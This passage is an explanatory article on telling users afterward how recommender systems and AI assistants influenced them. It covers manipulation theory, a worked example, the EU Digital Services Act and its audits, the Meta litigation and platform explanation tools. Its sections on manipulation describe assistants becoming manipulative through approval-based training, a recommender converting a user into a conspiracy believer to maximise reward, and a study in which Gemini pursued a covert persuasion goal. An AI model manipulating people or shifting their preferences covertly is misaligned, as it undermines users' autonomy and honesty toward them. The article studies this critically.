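# Showing users, after the fact, how AI systems shaped their decisions

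## What it means to look back at an AI system's influence

Disclosure after the fact means telling people about an influence once it has acted on them. Psychologists do this when they debrief participants after an experiment, explaining what the researchers did and why. The same practice could apply to software that affects what people read, buy and believe. Recommender systems and AI assistants matter most here because many people use them daily and both adjust to the individual user.

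A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, videos or products. The software typically estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch or share each candidate item, puts the items with the highest estimates near the top, and uses her reactions to refine later estimates. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning, a training method in which software adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. The reward is generally immediate engagement, such as a click. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the user therefore scores each item in whatever state of mind she is in when she sees it.

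An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that users talk to or write with. It is built on a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A recommender system mostly picks among things other people made, while an assistant composes a reply for one reader. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an assistant can become manipulative without anyone intending it. The human writing in its training data contains manipulation, and training on users' approval can reward whatever wins approval, including manipulation.

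### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence here means the difference a system makes to what a person believes, wants or chooses, compared with what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. If a shopper would have bought the same shoes anyway, the recommendation did not influence her purchase, however prominently it was displayed. Influence can be good or bad, so a news feed influences a reader whether it keeps her well informed or misleads her. It can also be unintended. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender system that maximizes engagement by steering users into a long video series, which they keep watching mainly because they have already put in so many hours.

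Manipulation is narrower than influence, and philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation. Most accounts distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which removes options until only one makes sense. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) observe that persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, and they define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, and the target neither notices nor could easily have noticed. On their account, targets learn of the manipulation only afterward, if at all.

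*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, makes the more cautious claim that manipulation "often" operates covertly. The caution seems right, because nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes. That entry sorts existing theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, but none of them covers every clear case.

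The disagreement matters in practice because disclosure can make a hidden influence visible but does not relieve pressure. A person may fully understand a guilt trip and still give in to it. Proving that someone was manipulated also does not show how much harm it did. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it.

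### Exposure, mechanism and effect

A user looking back can ask what the system showed or told them, why it did so, and what difference it made to them. These questions about exposure, mechanism and effect each need different evidence. Exposure needs a record of what appeared and when, mechanism needs an account of how the system came to show it, and effect needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

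Knowing what a system showed a user does not establish how it influenced her. Suppose she finds an advertisement for a doctor in her history. Susser and colleagues see little to worry about if the advertiser placed it on a health website for visitors who were looking for a doctor. They would condemn it if the doctor were a psychiatrist whose advertisements went to people the system had flagged as possibly depressed, at the hours when those people probably felt worst. The entry in her history could look the same in both cases.

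People can also remember everything they saw and still not know how it affected them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, among them a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI-written summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a last time after reading the other. The study measured each source's influence by the change in rating right after participants read it. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews for helpfulness in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27–28%. This analysis was exploratory, and helpfulness is an imperfect measure of perceived influence, since people can know that something unhelpful swayed them. Still, participants had only a few sources to keep track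 of over a few minutes, which is much easier than looking back over a year of scrolling.

The gap between mechanism and effect is less intuitive. A system that uses more manipulative tactics does not necessarily change more minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this relationship at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of pushing them toward one side. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

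On public policy topics, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Views shifted more in both AI groups than among the card readers, with no significant difference between the two AI groups. The instructed model did change more minds on some measures in finance and health, so manipulative cues and influence were loosely linked. But appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement toward the model's side. A user who finds a guilt trip in an old chat learns something about how the system treated her, but very little about whether the guilt trip changed her mind.

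### Why consent in advance is hard

Doctors ask permission before risky interventions. A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand because it is much the same for every patient. The operator of a feed or an assistant can describe far less in advance, because what the system does varies more from user to user.

Part of the trouble is that the system adapts to the user. The influence she will meet in June depends on what she clicks in May, so it does not yet exist in January. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the EU's draft AI Act, adds that machine learning can find weaknesses in one person's decision-making and tailor appeals to those weaknesses without her knowledge. Refusing to share data offers limited protection, because models can infer a good deal about her from people who resemble her.

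Small influences also add up. No recommender system can get a user addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues remark in the 2023 paper, but one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually. If someone had asked the user's permission at each step, she would probably have found nothing to object to.

Nobody can list the influences a user would be agreeing to, because designers do not fully understand how their own models behave. Cohen similarly considers privacy notices at the moment of data collection ineffective, because people cannot predict how companies will reuse data from one setting in many others, which makes manipulation largely unforeseeable.

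The main difficulty is that the influence may change the standards by which the user judges it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a toy model in which an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially wants never to see such content, even if he later comes to like it. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see it. Bob's original preferences give the first exposure a score of −100, and his new preferences give each later one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it grows with each further exposure. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will therefore convert Bob whenever it has more than two steps.

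The original Bob may not be the right person to decide either, since a different story with the same numbers can make the change look welcome. If Bob were instead someone who hates exercise and comes to love it, the earlier self's objections would look less authoritative. A system that always served a person's starting preferences could also hold back changes that would do her good. So consent in advance may be hard to obtain, and it is also unclear how much weight it should carry against later endorsement, meaning a person's approval, after the fact, of an influence she had not agreed to.

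### Before, during and after

Privacy notices are given before any influence occurs. Disclosure can also come during the influence, as a label on the output, such as a mark on a synthetic video or a note on how an advertiser chose the audience. Cohen thinks these labels can partly make up for the failure of advance notices, because they can expose an attempt at influence while the user can still decide otherwise. They miss a good deal, such as deceptive page designs and advertisements timed for when a user is vulnerable. Each label also covers only one item and cannot describe a gradual shift that is still under way.

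The full course of an AI system's influence can be described only afterward, when the user may have already bought the product or cast the vote. Learning about an influence also does not necessarily undo it. Susser and colleagues argue that merely notifying people that they are targets of manipulation will not neutralize it, and that they would need to understand who is manipulating them, with what strategies and why. Nearly all of that information concerns the mechanism of influence. Given what Wang and colleagues found about how well people understood what had influenced them, users should probably also receive an estimate of the effect. Wang and colleagues suggest interfaces that show users, after the fact, which source actually influenced them.

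### A worked example: from 40 to 60

Ines, an invented user, lives in a city that is debating a charge for driving into the center. She answers the same survey question twice, 18 months apart, and her support for the charge rises from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale. In between, she scrolls through a feed most days and talks to a chatbot most weeks. The 20-point rise is a preference shift, a change over time in what she wants or values, whatever its cause. She wants to know whether and how the feed and the chatbot contributed to it.

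Suppose Ines first gets an exposure record, which lists what each system showed or told her and when. It contains 1,200 posts about the charge, 800 of them in favor, and 30 chatbot conversations that touched on it. She now knows that her feed leaned two to one in favor of the charge, and she can look for arguments she hasn't seen. She still doesn't know how many of the posts she took in, whether her friends and newspapers leaned just as far, or why the feed leaned that way.

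Next, the two companies explain why their systems showed her what they did. The feed ranked those posts highly because she lingers on cycling videos, and people who do that tend to engage with posts in favor of the charge. No campaign paid for them. The chatbot had no instructions about the charge, but it tended to adopt the framing of her questions, which were mostly about cleaner air. With this information, she can rule out a paid campaign, change her settings and ask more neutral questions. But she can't tell from it whether the effect on her was 20 points or zero.

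For the effect, the natural move is to subtract 40 from 60. That treats her starting point as the counterfactual, and in their 2023 paper Carroll and colleagues explain why it is a poor one: people change without any manipulation, often for the better. Perhaps her bus got faster once traffic thinned. Suppose someone could know exactly where she would have ended up under other arrangements:

| What would have been different | Her support after 18 months | Effect of the actual systems |
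|---|---|---|
| Feed in plain date order, same chatbot | 54 | 6 points |
| Same feed, chatbot that always gave both sides | 57 | 3 points |
| Both of these changes | 52 | 8 points |
| No feed and no chatbot | 49 | 11 points |

Each row is the answer to a different question, so no single row is the true one, and Ines has to choose which question she means. The separate effects of 6 and 3 points sum to 9, but the two changes together account for 8, so there is no clean way to divide the credit between the feed and the chatbot. The effect could also have been negative: if she had been headed for 65 without the two systems, they would have held her back by 5 points. Nobody can observe these numbers for a single person, because only one version of the 18 months took place. Researchers can at best estimate them, for example by comparing groups of similar users.

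Even an exact figure would not show whether the eight points came from sound arguments about air quality or from frightening videos, and that difference matters. Asking Ines whether she minds does not solve this problem, because at 60 she judges the posts partly by views that the posts helped to form.

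## What the EU Digital Services Act tells users about their feeds

If Ines's city is in the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs much of what the operator of her feed must tell her. The European Parliament and Council adopted it in October 2022 as *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Small companies are exempt from many of its duties, while "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the most. These include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Ines's chatbot falls mainly under a different law, the EU AI Act.

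The DSA has a good deal to say about recommender systems, but nothing in it would give Ines the exposure record, the reasons or the estimate of effect that she was looking for. Its main transparency duties differ in whether they concern the individual user and in whether they look forward or back:

| Provision | What it requires | General or individual | Forward or back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27(1) and (2) | A description of the recommender system in the terms and conditions | General | Forward |
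| Article 27(3) | A control for switching between ranking options | Individual choice, no individual information | Forward |
| Article 38 | A feed option without profiling, on very large platforms | Individual choice, no individual information | Forward |
| Article 25 | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces | General | Forward |
| Article 37 | A yearly independent audit of very large platforms | General | Back |
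| Article 40 | Access to very large platforms' data for regulators and approved researchers | General | Mostly back |
| Article 17 | A notice to a person whose content the service has restricted | Individual | Back |

### Descriptions and choices

Article 27(1) requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. Under Article 27(2), a platform must name the criteria that matter most in selecting what a user sees and explain why some count more than others. It does not have to publish weights or formulas. A company could plausibly comply by writing that it chooses posts based on which accounts a user follows, what she has reacted to and how recent each post is, and that her reactions count most because they best predict what she will enjoy.

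The parameters must also "explain why certain information is suggested to the recipient of the service". That sounds like a promise to explain Ines's own feed, but the explanation belongs in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everybody. She would learn that reactions matter. She wouldn't learn that lingering on cycling videos had brought her hundreds of posts in favor of the driving charge. (Explanations attached to single posts, and her rights under data protection law, can bring her somewhat closer.)

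The wording also leaves companies a lot of room for interpretation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the law defines neither "plain and intelligible language" nor the "most significant" criteria, so platforms and their auditors have had to interpret both terms themselves.

Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several ways of ranking content must provide a control that lets users choose one and change their choice at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens. A setting five menus deep would presumably not comply, nor would one that quietly switched back whenever the user closed the app, because the user's choice would not last.

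Article 27(3) does not by itself require a platform to offer more than one ranking. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling, which means the automated use of a person's data to infer their interests or traits. Article 38 does not specify how that option must rank posts, so it could be a feed in date order or one that shows everyone the most popular posts. The option also doesn't have to be the default, so a platform can keep showing the profiled feed to users who never change the setting.

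Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers often call such interfaces dark patterns. The ban does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. If a regulator concludes that a platform used a banned design, the article does not require the company to tell the people whom the design steered.

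### Looking back at the platform

Articles 37 and 40 do allow scrutiny after the fact, but of the platform as a whole. Under Article 37, very large platforms pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors assess whether the company met its duties under the DSA and give an opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative. The company later publishes the report, with confidential parts removed. Ines can read it and may learn whether the controls on her feed worked during the previous year, but she won't find anything in it about her own feed.

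Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to much richer data. Regulators can require very large platforms to provide data for checking compliance and to explain how their recommender systems work. Researchers can apply for data through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

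A delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adds to a law, has governed this process since 29 October 2025. Its introductory text gives examples of data that researchers may request, including individual users' histories of exposure and engagement, and the results of platforms' tests of new features. These are close to what Ines wanted. An exposure history would record what the feed showed people like her, and a platform's own experiments could help researchers estimate what difference the ranking made.

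An approved researcher could in principle learn more about Ines's feed through the DSA than Ines could. But the researcher's job is to study risks to society and publish the results, while protecting the personal data in the dataset. Article 40 doesn't set up a way to tell Ines what the researcher found about her. She might read years later that feeds like hers had shifted opinion by three points on average, without knowing whether her own feed had changed her opinion.

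The public archive of advertisements that Article 39 of the DSA requires of very large platforms has the same gap. It keeps each advertisement for a year after it last appeared and lists who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Ines could find out that a campaign for the driving charge had targeted residents of her city, but not whether she had seen it, because the archive must leave out personal data about the audience.

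### Who gets an individual notice

Article 17 requires a platform to send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules. The same duty applies when it suspends an account or cuts off payments. The statement must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. It must describe the facts behind the decision, identify the legal or contractual ground, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to contest the decision.

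Suppose Ines writes a post against the charge and the platform demotes it for breaking its rules on false information. She gets a notice, but the neighbors who would otherwise have read her post do not, although the decision also changed what they saw. If the recommender system had instead ranked her post low because few people seemed likely to click on it, Article 17 would not require notifying anyone, even if just as few people saw the post.

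There are decent reasons for treating the two cases differently. A restriction is a single decision that takes something away from an identifiable person, who needs to know the grounds to appeal it. Each user gets thousands of recommendations a month, most of them trivial, and nobody would read a notice for each one. This is a good argument against notices for individual items, but a much weaker one against an occasional summary of which topics a feed had favored and why.

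The DSA does require notice to consumers afterward in one situation. Under Article 32, an online marketplace that learns it hosted the sale of an illegal product must inform those who bought it during the previous six months, if it has their contact details. The notice must say that the product was illegal, who sold it and how buyers can seek redress. EU lawmakers did not extend this requirement to people whose feeds had influenced them. Identifying those people would be harder than identifying buyers, because a platform doesn't know whose mind it changed.

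### What the first auditors tested

Because users receive no individual notice, they depend on regulators, researchers and auditors to examine the system for them. Solarova and colleagues studied the auditors' work by reading four reports, about 180 pages in all, from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the two accounting firms tested the same legal duties, starting with the feed controls in Articles 27(3) and 38.

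At YouTube, EY's auditors compared the recommender system's output before and after they changed the options, and concluded that a user's selection influenced the main parameters. The published report doesn't give the size of the change. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that it had inspected the service and established that a control was available and that users could reach it directly and easily. This is a weaker test than the one at YouTube, because a control can be easy to find and still do very little. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, even though people use the two platforms quite differently.

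KPMG was more guarded about TikTok. It "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems, so it couldn't determine whether selecting an option had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, whereas the platforms whose auditors expressed no such doubts received positive ones. Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditors faced comparable technical difficulties everywhere, and that the auditor that admitted to them gave the worse result. The results might still reflect real differences between the platforms.

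The auditors' methods also differed on other duties. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. For Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY treated users' stated age as reasonable certainty. Under that reading, a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would presumably count as an adult.

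These reports support only limited conclusions. Solarova and colleagues saw just the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also argue for an additional kind of audit from their own field of research. Still, the published reports are what users and outside experts get, and they do not contain enough evidence to judge whether the controls made much difference.

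### Why a check at one moment misses gradual influence

The audits followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. Its techniques include inspecting documents and code, interviewing managers, and watching a procedure and repeating it. These techniques suit systems that stay the same unless somebody deliberately changes them. If two managers have to approve every payment in March, they will most likely still have to in April. But recommender systems keep learning from new data, and companies constantly run experiments on them, so a control that worked on the day of the audit may work less well a few weeks later. Solarova and colleagues therefore consider the time limit structural and think better training for auditors would not fix it.

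Audits can also miss gradual influence on users. Ines saw 1,200 posts about the driving charge in 18 months, or about two a day. An auditor who opened her feed on any one day would have found a couple of posts about local traffic and no cause for concern. The two-to-one tilt only becomes visible over weeks or months, and only in her particular feed. Even if the auditors had come back every day to test the control, they would have checked only whether she could switch to another feed, not whether the feed had changed her mind.

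Solarova and colleagues want to keep the existing audits, which they consider essential for checking things like security and governance, and add algorithmic audits. In an algorithmic audit, researchers create artificial users, have them use the platform and record what it shows them. In one proposed design, some accounts pose as 14- to 17-year-olds and others as 18- to 25-year-olds with the same interests. Each account spends up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days. If the younger accounts don't see significantly fewer advertisements matched to their interests than the older ones, the researchers would infer that the platform profiles minors for advertising.

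A similar audit could track how a feed changes as it adapts to a user who likes cycling videos. This would improve on a single inspection because it observes the system over time. The method's proponents acknowledge that scripted accounts don't behave like real people, that each audit covers a small part of what a platform does, and that existing studies have proved hard to replicate. The method also can't measure influence in the sense that matters to Ines, because an artificial user can record 1,200 posts but has no opinion about the driving charge for them to change.

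All of this evidence comes from the first round of annual audits. Solarova and colleagues expect that later audits may use better methods, so their criticisms of EY and KPMG don't necessarily apply to later reports. The structural point is more likely to still apply, because it concerns the type of audit rather than how well a particular firm carried it out.

### The dispute over Meta's feed controls

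Courts and regulators have since considered whether people on Facebook and Instagram can easily choose a feed without profiling, a question EY had answered in Meta's favor. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, with EDRi, GFF and Convocation Research + Design, complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, on behalf of an Irish user of both platforms. They filed in Ireland because Meta has its EU base there, which makes the Irish regulator responsible for much of the DSA's enforcement against Meta. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the four groups, gives their account of what followed.

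While the regulator was still assessing the complaint, Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands. It won in 2025, and in March 2026 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta was violating the DSA. The court ordered Meta to remove deceptive design from the two apps and to let users easily reach and choose a feed without profiling. Meta then changed the apps for users in the Netherlands only. The groups complain that this leaves everyone else in the EU with apps that break the law. But a Dutch court's orders have no force outside the Netherlands, so the ruling did not require Meta to change the apps elsewhere.

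The ruling also casts doubt on the earlier audit. EY had reported that the control on Facebook was directly and easily accessible, yet two Dutch courts found against Meta on much the same issue. The apps may have changed in between, and a court that hears both sides can examine an interface in ways an auditor might not. Even so, the outcome suggests that an auditor's confirmation that a control exists is weak evidence that ordinary users can find and use it.

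On 5 May 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced two formal investigations in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). It opened them after reviews by its supervision team and an assessment of complaints. The regulator is examining whether users can select and change their preferred feed directly and easily, as Article 27(3) requires, and whether the interfaces manipulate them away from the feed that doesn't use profiling, which Article 25(1) would forbid. A finding against Meta could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover. It could also lead to changes across the EU, which is why the groups behind the complaint consider it so important.

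Meta went to the Irish High Court on 13 July 2026 to stop both investigations (date from The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026). According to Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, a judge gave the company permission to pursue two judicial reviews, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Meta argues that the regulator exceeded its powers, partly by investigating the wrong company. The investigations concern Meta Platforms Inc, the parent company in California, but Meta says that only its Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd, provides the two platforms in the EU.

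This argument matters, even though it does not address whether the feed controls comply with the law. The DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a service and sets the maximum fine as a share of the provider's turnover, so which company counts as the provider could affect who is responsible for a breach and how large the fine could be. A company is also entitled to insist that a regulator stay within its powers before defending itself on the substance. The Irish regulator has so far only opened investigations and has not shown that Meta broke the law.

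Rulings in similar cases have gone against that argument. The High Court had already heard challenges from Elon Musk's X and from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, before Meta brought its own. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reported that the court rejected a challenge by Musk on 18 November 2026. The judge called it a form of lead judgment that would allow shorter ones in "the other cases", according to the same article. The court also lifted a stay on the investigation he had challenged, Irish Legal News' *High Court* reported.

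A second challenge by Musk failed in December. The winning side argued that "provider" could cover more than one legal entity (O'Loughlin, 2026, *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog*). If the court reads the word the same way in Meta's case, the company's argument about its Irish subsidiary will be much harder to sustain, though the details of its corporate structure could still make a difference. Meta's challenges were due back in court in October 2026, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

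If the regulator eventually won on every point, Ines would get a control that was easier to find and kept the setting she chose. She could switch off profiling for a week and count the posts for and against the driving charge. An even split would give her some evidence that profiling was tilting her feed. But a week is short, and the debate may have changed since she formed her view. She would also be comparing two present-day feeds, and neither the control nor the comparison would show her what was in her feed over the previous 18 months.

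### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the law would turn the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations on digital fairness. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law came into force. For some widespread infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

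Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would cover every trader with an online interface, including ordinary web shops. It would also close most of the gap the DSA left by excluding practices covered by existing consumer law. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a full new law.

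Other articles deal with influence more directly. Influencers would have to label each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use sensitive data such as health information to target anyone. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't include it. The psychiatrist's advertisement that Susser and colleagues objected to might still be illegal, if the flag for possible depression counted as health data. Targeting people when they seem lonely would probably carry less legal risk.

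In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, a first assessment of the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say it puts many valuable ideas into legal language, but they question its scope, its coherence and whether it would protect people effectively. They also want lawmakers to consider how well it would deal with AI agents and personalized prices.

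None of these provisions on interfaces, influencers and advertising would add disclosure after the fact. The bans are meant to prevent an influence, and the labels appear while it is happening. A breach of the new rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so a shopper pushed into a purchase by a banned design could seek a remedy under consumer law. But she would first have to find out about the design, and these provisions would not require the trader to tell her.

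## Explanations and personal data that users can obtain from platforms

The DSA does not require a platform to tell a user why it showed her a particular post, unless the post is an advertisement. Some companies have offered such explanations anyway. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) introduced a tool called "Why this video" for the app's main feed. A user who opened the share panel on a video and tapped a question mark would see reasons for the recommendation. These were of four kinds: her activity, such as her viewing, comments and searches; accounts she followed or that TikTok had suggested; recent content from her region; and content popular there. The company said it would add more detail over time.

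An accurate tool of this kind could have shown Ines that her cycling videos were behind the tilt in her feed.

### Testing TikTok's reasons

Most users can't check such reasons, because few people remember every comment they have left and nobody outside TikTok knows which videos it considers similar. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) addressed this by using automated accounts whose behavior they controlled. Some accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked or shared them or followed other accounts. The researchers collected the recommended videos with TikTok's explanations, then compared each explanation with information about the video and with what the account had done.

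Many of the explanations did not match the account's behavior. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, which may well have been true but would apply equally to millions of other people.

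A false reason can be worse than a vague one because it suggests to the user that she caused the recommendation by doing something she never did. The cause of the errors is unclear, but TikTok's announcement grouped comments with watching, liking and searching, so the company may have used one stock sentence for several signals. That would make the mistake more understandable, but the sentence would still mislead users.

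The audit could catch explanations that cited actions the user never took, but it could not confirm that a real action had influenced a recommendation. If Ines had commented on cycling videos, "You commented on similar videos" would be accurate, but her comments might still have had nothing to do with the recommendation. Finding out would require running her account again without the comments. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a technique that could do something close to this. They copy an account's viewing history into fresh accounts, check that TikTok treats the copies alike, and then change how one copy behaves. They have used it to test TikTok's controls, but not its explanations.

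Some recommendations may have little reason behind them. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts side by side and had them do exactly the same things. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, the two feeds were only 10% similar. On a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared even one hashtag, accounts with the same setup had feeds that were 80–90% similar. TikTok's choice of broad topics may therefore be fairly predictable even when its choice of a particular video is close to random. Sometimes the accurate explanation for a video would be that the system was trying something out, which none of TikTok's four kinds of reason covers.

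Solarova and colleagues report that the explanations had disappeared by the time they wrote their 2026 paper. TikTok had introduced the tool voluntarily, so the company was presumably free to withdraw it.

### Facebook's explanations of advertisements

Several years earlier, Andreou and colleagues had found similar problems with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations for ads (*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, 2018). Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected the ads they saw and the explanations that came with them. The researchers then bought ads targeted at these volunteers, so they could compare Facebook's explanations with the targeting criteria they had used.

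The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertiser had combined several characteristics, Facebook tended to reveal only one of them, apparently the one that applied to the most people. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both music and debt relief, for example, Facebook would probably mention only music. An advertiser could therefore hide its use of a sensitive interest by adding a very common one.

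The law has since partly caught up. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, list transparency requirements for advertisements among the DSA's main additions to earlier law. Under Article 26, a platform must let users see, from the advertisement itself, who paid for it and the "main parameters" that determined who would see it. Here too, platforms have some discretion over what counts as "main". Article 26 would not have entitled Ines to any of this information, because no campaign paid for the posts in her feed.

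### Lists of inferred interests

Newer tools show users a profile of their interests instead of a reason for each post. Instagram announced one, "Your Algorithm", on 10 December 2025 in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). The tool first covered Reels, Instagram's short videos, and later Explore, the page for finding new content. Instagram added the main feed in June 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

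A user who opens the tool sees topics that Meta's AI has inferred she is interested in from her recent activity. She can remove topics, add new ones and name things she wants to see less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. These topics are more personal than those in TikTok's "Manage Topics" tool, which, according to Search Engine Land, offers everyone the same generic categories, such as travel or current affairs. But users can't ask Instagram for fewer advertisements, nor can they ask for more posts from accounts they follow, the latter according to Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

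If Ines had used such a tool, "cycling" would probably have been on her list, and perhaps "local politics". She could have deleted either one. The list would be less useful for looking back, because it shows what the company infers about her now, not what it inferred 14 months ago. It also doesn't show which side of an issue the posts take. "Local politics" covers posts on both sides of the driving charge, so the list could stay the same while her feed went from balanced to lopsided. Nobody outside Meta can easily tell how closely the list matches what the ranking models use, though an audit like the one of TikTok's reasons would be a good start.

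Correcting a profile may not have a lasting effect, either. Kaplan and colleagues tested this on TikTok, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. The researchers copied this history into several new accounts. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested". For the final 200, some copies went back to watching videos on the topic.

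Both ways of signaling disinterest reduced the unwanted videos. The "Not Interested" button usually worked better, although TikTok had put it in the share menu or behind a long press. When the copies went back to watching the topic, many of their feeds filled up with it again, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. A person who watches cooking videos may well want to see them, but a feed that responds this way gives little help to someone who is trying to break a habit and relapses once. If Instagram's tool works in a similar way, Ines could delete "cycling" and get it back by lingering on a few posts about bicycles.

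### What data protection law lets users demand

Users in the EU can request more than a company chooses to show them. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. The first copy is free, and the company normally has a month to respond, or up to three for complicated requests. Personal data includes what the company has observed, such as a user's viewing history, and generally also what it has inferred, such as an interest in cycling. Ines could send one request to the operator of her feed and another to the company behind her chatbot.

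Many platforms have a button for downloading personal data, which is quicker than requesting it by letter. The file may contain less than the law entitles the user to, so someone who wants everything may still have to send a letter.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to more than copies of their data. It applies to the decisions covered by Article 22, which are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. When a company makes such a decision about a person, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) requires this information "at least in those cases", so it is debatable whether companies also owe it to people affected by other automated decisions.

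In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer too great a risk. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached this result, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to say much, citing trade secrets.

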